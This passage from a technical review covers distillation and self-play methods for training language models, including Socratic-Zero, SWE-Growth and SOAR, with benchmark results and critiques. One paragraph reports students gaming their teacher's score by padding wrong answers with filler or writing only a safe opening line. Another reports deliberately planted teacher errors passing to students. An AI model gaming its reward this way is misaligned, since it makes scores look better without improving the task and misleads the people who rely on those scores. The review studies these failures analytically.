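Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% after the first pass, and 40%, 40% and 20% after the last. The teacher assigns them 51%, 36% and 13%, so the token whose probability rose between the passes becomes the most likely. Adding this teacher to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks to 64.2, compared with 61.2 before training and 62.3 with GRPO alone. Another self-teacher, which was given information about the solution but used no reward, reached 61.8. Each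 method had a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be partly luck.

Some of the benefit may not need a teacher. According to Tang and Yang, Ding and Zhang matched the reasoning gains of on-policy distillation in 2026 just by suppressing tokens to which the student itself gave a low probability. Distillation seems to make a student more reliable at things it can already do, and a copy of the student or a simple rule may be enough for that. It can also pass on facts and methods that the student lacks, which have to come from outside it.

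### Can the student pass the teacher?

Pure distillation trains the student to match the teacher, since its loss is lowest when the two models give identical probabilities. Small students usually still perform much worse than the teacher. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B students that learned to reason at length reached 76%, 46% and 34% of the teacher's single-attempt accuracy.

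A more accurate teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. Wang and colleagues distilled four teachers into the same 1.7B student. The most accurate teacher, a 4B model with extra reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. A 1.7B teacher with similar training produced the best student. To explain this, the researchers measured whether each teacher gave higher scores to the student's correct attempts than to its wrong ones. The 4B teacher scored the wrong attempts higher throughout training. It could solve problems in its own style, but its token probabilities were a poor guide to which of the student's attempts would succeed.

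A reward gives the student a way past its teacher. Zhang shows that if the teacher is right with probability p, and training perfectly balances the reward against staying close to the teacher, the student is right with probability

$$q = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β is the weight on staying close. With p = 10% and β = 0.5, q is 45%. With the paper's actual setting of β = 0.01, q would be almost 100% even if the teacher were right once in a million attempts. Real training comes nowhere near this because of the sampling limit on reinforcement learning. The formula therefore shows that the teacher is no fixed ceiling once there is a reward, but it does not predict how far past the teacher a student will get.

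In a few cases, a student has surpassed its teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) used an 8B teacher trained with GRPO on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which solved 64.5% of them. A 0.6B student eventually surpassed it using the paper's method, which adjusted the weight on distillation over the first 45 updates. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student collapsed midway through training and never caught up.

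*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) extrapolates between two models much as Zhang does between passes. It compares a teacher with an earlier reference model, then pushes the student further in the direction the teacher had moved. The researchers trained copies of one model on different subjects to make several specialist teachers, then distilled them all back into the original model, which then outperformed the specialists. Outside documents can also help a student surpass its teacher, as they did for the 8B model trained on GPT-4's rewrites.

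### What students lose and what they copy

Distillation can also make a model worse at problems it used to solve. Cai and colleagues counted 38 test problems that their trained models failed but the starting models had solved within 256 attempts, though some of these losses could be due to chance in sampling. They chose to use few traces partly because large-scale distillation can cause forgetting.

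A student can also learn to raise the score its teacher gives it without getting better at the task. Wang and colleagues found that some students' average score per token kept rising while their accuracy fell. Some students padded their solutions with filler. For example, if a wrong solution has a total score of −100 over 500 tokens, its average is −0.2, but adding 4,500 tokens that each score zero improves the average to −0.02. Other students wrote only a safe opening, such as "We are given the problem". In their tests, limiting how much any single token could count prevented both failures.

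*Solving Without Stopping* describes a related problem that arises without such an exploit. The share of the 0.6B student's responses that finished their reasoning fell from 58% in the first five training steps to 11% in the next five. The teacher almost never indicated a better place to stop. In a typical run-on response, it gave stopping a probability of at most about one in ten million at any point. Small students often wrote down the correct value early, then continued until they ran out of space. They had learned to reason at length like the teacher, but not to stop when finished. Copying traces can be just as shallow, as with the search agent that lost much of its variety by imitating templated examples.

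Teachers pass on their mistakes too. Li and colleagues trained teachers to end a list of eight items after the seventh in about a fifth of their outputs, an error the students almost never made. Training the students with a forward KL loss raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 steps. Reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points, but three of eight Qwen3 students learned the error over 210 steps. Students that already made the mistake in as little as 0.11% of their outputs learned it quickly under either loss. The usual test, which takes the most probable token at each step, missed the error in Qwen3 models, so Li and colleagues recommend checking sampled outputs as well.

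Reverse KL is poor at teaching new facts, and for the same reason it slows the spread of new errors. Mixing it with forward KL does not easily let a student learn the facts without the errors. In Tang and Yang's tests, one such mixture taught both facts and branching better than either loss alone, but Li and colleagues found that as little as 5% forward KL passed on the planted mistake. A developer who wants a teacher to add new knowledge therefore has to check what the teacher gets wrong.

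## Stronger teachers that set problems and diagnose failures

A teacher can also help by changing what the student practises, without writing out solutions. This might matter in self-play because the proposer usually has little knowledge that the solver lacks. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes that both roles start from the same pretrained model in most self-play systems.

### What a proposer from the same base misses

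Suppose a model is weak at modular arithmetic and its proposer writes only one problem about it in every 100,000. About nine in ten rounds of 10,000 problems would include none, while a teacher that had read the solver's failed tests could set hundreds. When the proposer does write one, its answer key may contain the same mistake as the solver's answer, and the loop would count the match as a success. Something similar happened in the experiment with a planted misreading of "at most", where the proposers wrote almost no tasks that could have exposed the solver's new mistake.

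Acikgoz and colleagues suspect something similar in Tool-R0 and describe the stalled proposer and solver as "mutually aligned". Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, argue that a proposer that writes its own answer keys must be stronger than the solver, and that this is unrealistic when both start from the same base model. They therefore give the proposer passages from a large collection of mathematical text. The passages helped models with at least 1.5 billion weights but not smaller ones. In *SPARK* (2026), only the proposer sees a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts. The paper describes this difference in information as the loop's only source of learning signal.

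Self-play can still have blind spots when it uses outside text. Zhang and colleagues' loop keeps a question only if the solver's answer matches the proposer's in more than a fifth of attempts. It would therefore discard a question about a name like "kocito", which the solver never guesses.

The argument is strongest for facts, since a proposer can't write questions about a treaty that never appeared in its training data. It is weaker for methods, because a proposer can write problems that it can't solve, for instance by working backwards from an answer.

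### Socratic-Zero

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-Zero*, let a much stronger model set the problems. The solver is Qwen3-8B-Base and the teacher is a fixed Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The loop starts with 100 questions from the MATH training set, chosen so that the base model solves each in 10% to 70% of attempts. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver writes eight solutions to every problem, and the teacher marks them.
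2. Training makes the correct solutions more probable relative to the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, a reference solution serves as the correct one.
3. The teacher reads a failed solution, identifies the mistake and writes a new problem that targets it, along with a solution. If the solver got a problem right every time, the teacher writes a harder version.
4. A third model, the *generator*, learns to write the teacher's new problem when given the old problem and the failed solution.

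In one example, the original problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 10! + 6 and 11! + 14. The teacher's version uses 12! + 8 and 13! + 26, and the same method solves it. The solver subtracts 13 times the first number from the second, which leaves −78, then finds which factors of 78 divide 12! + 8. But both problems have the answer 2, so a solver could get the new one right by noticing that both numbers are even.

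The generator's training gives more weight to problems of moderate difficulty. If s is the solver's success rate on a new problem, the problem's utility is

$$U = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

A problem that the solver gets right in four of eight attempts has a utility of 1. Two successes give 0.46, and zero or eight give 0.04. Weighting all problems equally instead of by utility lowered the average result by only 0.2 points.

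The table gives the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. LLM2LLM is an earlier method that also generates new questions from a model's failures.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9 |
| Supervised training on 1,500 problems | 35.9 |
| The same, then a fixed set of synthetic problems | 40.7 |
| The same, then LLM2LLM | 40.9 |
| The same, then Socratic-Zero, round 1 | 38.7 |
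| Socratic-Zero, round 2 | 41.7 |
| Socratic-Zero, round 3 | 56.1 |

The model gained 20.2 points over its supervised starting point. The abstract reports this as the gain over earlier methods of synthesising data, but the lead over those methods is about 15 points. Most of that lead appeared in the third round, when the score jumped by 14.4 points. Two other base models gained 9.5 and 8.5 points over their supervised starting points without any such jump, so those figures are probably a better guide to what the method can do.

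The generator did learn to set more useful problems. A separate 8B model averaged 37.7 after training on the generator's problems, 35.0 after training on problems the same 32B model wrote before learning from the teacher, and 37.1 after training on the teacher's own problems. The teacher still screened all these problems by trying to solve them.

*Socratic-Zero* describes its method as "data-free" in its subtitle, but the method needs the 100 seed questions, the 1,500 supervised problems and a teacher with nearly thirty times as many weights as the solver. Without the supervised start, the solver's score on AIME 2024 rose from 9.6% to only 12.0%, whereas it reached 28.0% with that start. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of diagnosing mistakes, because the teacher marked the solver's work and wrote solutions as well. The teacher writes no new problems from those that the solver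 fails on all eight attempts, so the diagnosis covers only occasional failures.

### SWE-Growth

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, concentrate on the problems that the solver always fails. Their loop trains a model to repair software. A proposer puts a bug into a working program, the solver tries to fix it, and the program's tests decide whether the repair works. Both roles start from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. The teacher, a somewhat stronger Qwen model, writes no bugs. It tries to repair the same bugs as the solver, and the loop compares their success rates:

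$$\Delta = s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{solver}}$$

A trial on 63 bugs shows why this could help. The solver tried each bug four times. It failed every time on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three, so 79% of the bugs provided no training signal for GRPO. The teacher fixed 17 of the 47 at least once.

The loop first trains the solver on the teacher's successful repairs, then lets it try again before choosing bugs for reinforcement learning.

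| Solver's successes in four attempts | Teacher's successes in four attempts | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | Copy the teacher's repairs |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | None |
| 1 to 3 | More than the solver | Reinforcement learning |
| 1 to 3 | No more than the solver | None |
| 4 | Any number | None |

The proposer receives a reward when its bug qualifies for either kind of training. It therefore learns to write bugs that the teacher can fix more reliably than the solver can, but the proposer still draws on the same base model's knowledge.

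The self-play loops in the next table ran for two rounds after an initial stage. SWE-Growth started from 101 real software issues, and its solver first trained on some repairs by another outside model, Kimi K3. Scores are percentages of tasks completed. TerminalBench tests command-line work, which the solver did not practise.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
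| Copying a teacher, without self-play | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| SWE-Growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |

The fourth row is the important comparison, because that loop also had the teacher's repairs but did not use the gap to choose bugs for reinforcement learning or to reward the proposer. SWE-Growth beats it on SWE-bench Pro by 1.8 points, or about 13 of 731 tasks. Liang and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant, but their test compares three evaluations of the trained models and doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. There was also very little training, with only 14 updates in the first full round at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a two-hundredth of the rate in the 15-round self-play runs.

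Removing parts of the method in that round lowered both scores. On SWE-bench Pro, copying alone gave 29.1% and reinforcement learning alone gave 28.5%, against 30.2% for both together. Choosing bugs by the gap between two fixed models gave 28.2%, so an old diagnosis seems to help little once the solver has changed. In the second round, reinforcement learning alone reached 31.4%, close to the full method's 31.7%, so the teacher's repairs may matter mainly at the start.

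The teacher does not have to be better than the solver overall. A 9B teacher that solved slightly fewer SWE-bench Pro tasks than the untrained solver still helped the solver improve from 195 to 208 of 688 tasks (30.2%). A much stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not help much more. It scored 51.2% itself, and the solver trained with it reached 31.1%.

After one round with the default teacher, the solver fixed 20 tasks that neither it nor the teacher had fixed before. This is weak evidence of new ability, because each model attempted each task only once. On a slightly larger set, the solver gained 65 tasks and lost 44. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

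### A problem-setter from the same model

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested whether a loop can find useful problems without a stronger model. Their system, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a set of mathematics problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. One copy, the proposer, writes 64 questions with answers, and the other trains on them for ten steps. SOAR then tests the trained solver on 64 of the hard problems and rewards the proposer for the improvement:

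$$R = \text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy before training}$$

If the solver goes from one correct answer to three, the reward is 2/64, or about 0.03. If recent rewards have averaged more than 0.01, the improved solver then becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the solver returns to its earlier weights. The proposer never sees the hard problems.

A model trained only on hard problems solved 9.6% of held-out hard MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts. Making four times as many attempts per problem during training raised that by 2.8 percentage points, while adding SOAR's questions to the training raised it by 9.3. On a second set of competition problems, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points.

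Many of the questions were faulty. According to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sundaram and colleagues used as a judge, only 32.8% had a fully correct solution and 63% were well posed. One question asks for the least Tom can pay if he buys more than one tarp for a garden of 15 by 8 metres at $10.50 per square metre. The proposer's answer, $1,260, is the price of only one tarp.

When Sundaram and colleagues instead rewarded the proposer for moderate difficulty, as most self-play systems do, 55% of its questions had correct solutions, but the solver learned less from them. The questions were much less varied, and the solver made almost no progress with one of the three proposers trained this way. An untrained copy of the model sometimes wrote questions that worked as well as SOAR's, so SOAR's training mainly made the proposer more reliable.

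This weakens the shared-blind-spot argument for mathematics. Training did not make the proposer better at the hard problems, yet it learned to write questions that helped the solver with them. But the solver may have been building on rare successes, since 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence). The base model also solved some of the problems when Sundaram and colleagues sampled it again.

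SOAR can do without an outside problem-setter because people supplied hard problems with correct answers, which the loop needs to measure progress. It also takes a lot of compute, because the proposer trains for up to 200 steps and each step requires training many copies of the solver. If easier problems already exist, using them takes less compute and can work better. SOAR's questions produced 75% as much improvement on MATH as adding 6,750 human-written problems did, and 50% as much on the second set. A random 128 of the human problems helped about as much as all 6,750.

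### Calling for help after a stall

A loop could also train on its own problems until it stalls and only then add outside ones. Wang and colleagues, whose stopping rule ends a loop when its text stops changing, tested this in September 2026. They searched public mathematics collections for questions that resembled the model's failures.

To do this, they trained one small language model on the question-answer pairs that the solver had got right and another on those it had got wrong. If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average number of bits per token that the two models need to encode an outside question e, its score is

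$$C^d(e) = \ell_+(e) - \ell_-(e)$$

A question that takes 1.6 bits per token under the first model and 1.3 under the second scores 0.3, so it looks more like the failures. The question must also differ from the previous round's text. The solver then writes and checks its own answers, as it did before the stall.

This raised the 4B model's average mathematics score from 53.55 to 55.67. Selecting questions only by their resemblance to failures beat selecting them at random, by difficulty or by novelty, at every number of added questions. Combining resemblance with novelty worked best from 1,500 questions upwards. But the 2.12-point gain is relative to stopping, so random questions would probably have produced some of it too. Wang and colleagues did not try adding the questions earlier, so the result doesn't show that a loop should wait until it stalls before getting help.

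Their diagnosis also misses topics on which the solver is consistently wrong, because the loop uses a majority vote to decide which answers are wrong. The vote can identify topics on which the solver is inconsistent, but finding consistent errors requires an outside answer key.

### Diagnosis and new knowledge together

Acikgoz and colleagues propose letting self-play run until it stalls, having a teacher find the persistent failures, supplying the missing knowledge, and then resuming self-play. Each of these systems includes only some of those steps.

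| System | How it finds weaknesses | What it supplies | When help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic-Zero | The teacher reads wrong solutions | Problems and solutions | Every round |
| SWE-Growth | The teacher attempts the same tasks | Working repairs | Every round |
| SOAR | A fixed test measures progress | A score for the proposer | Every round |
| Wang and colleagues' loop | Questions resemble past failures | Questions without answers | After a stall |

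SWE-Growth comes closest, because it checks for persistent failures and supplies demonstrations that the solver could not produce in its own attempts. Its benchmarks don't show whether the solver lacked a fact about the software or just failed to find the bug. The experiments with renamed library functions did put identifiable new facts into a model's weights, but the researchers chose those facts in advance, so the experiments didn't require diagnosing what was missing.

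Researchers could test the whole proposal on Tool-R0's small models. After the third round, they could train one copy of a model on documentation for the tools it persistently misuses, a second on the same amount of randomly chosen documentation, and a third on more exercises with tools it already handles well. All three would then return to self-play. If only the first copy started improving again, that would be good evidence that missing knowledge had caused the plateau and that the teacher had correctly identified what was missing.
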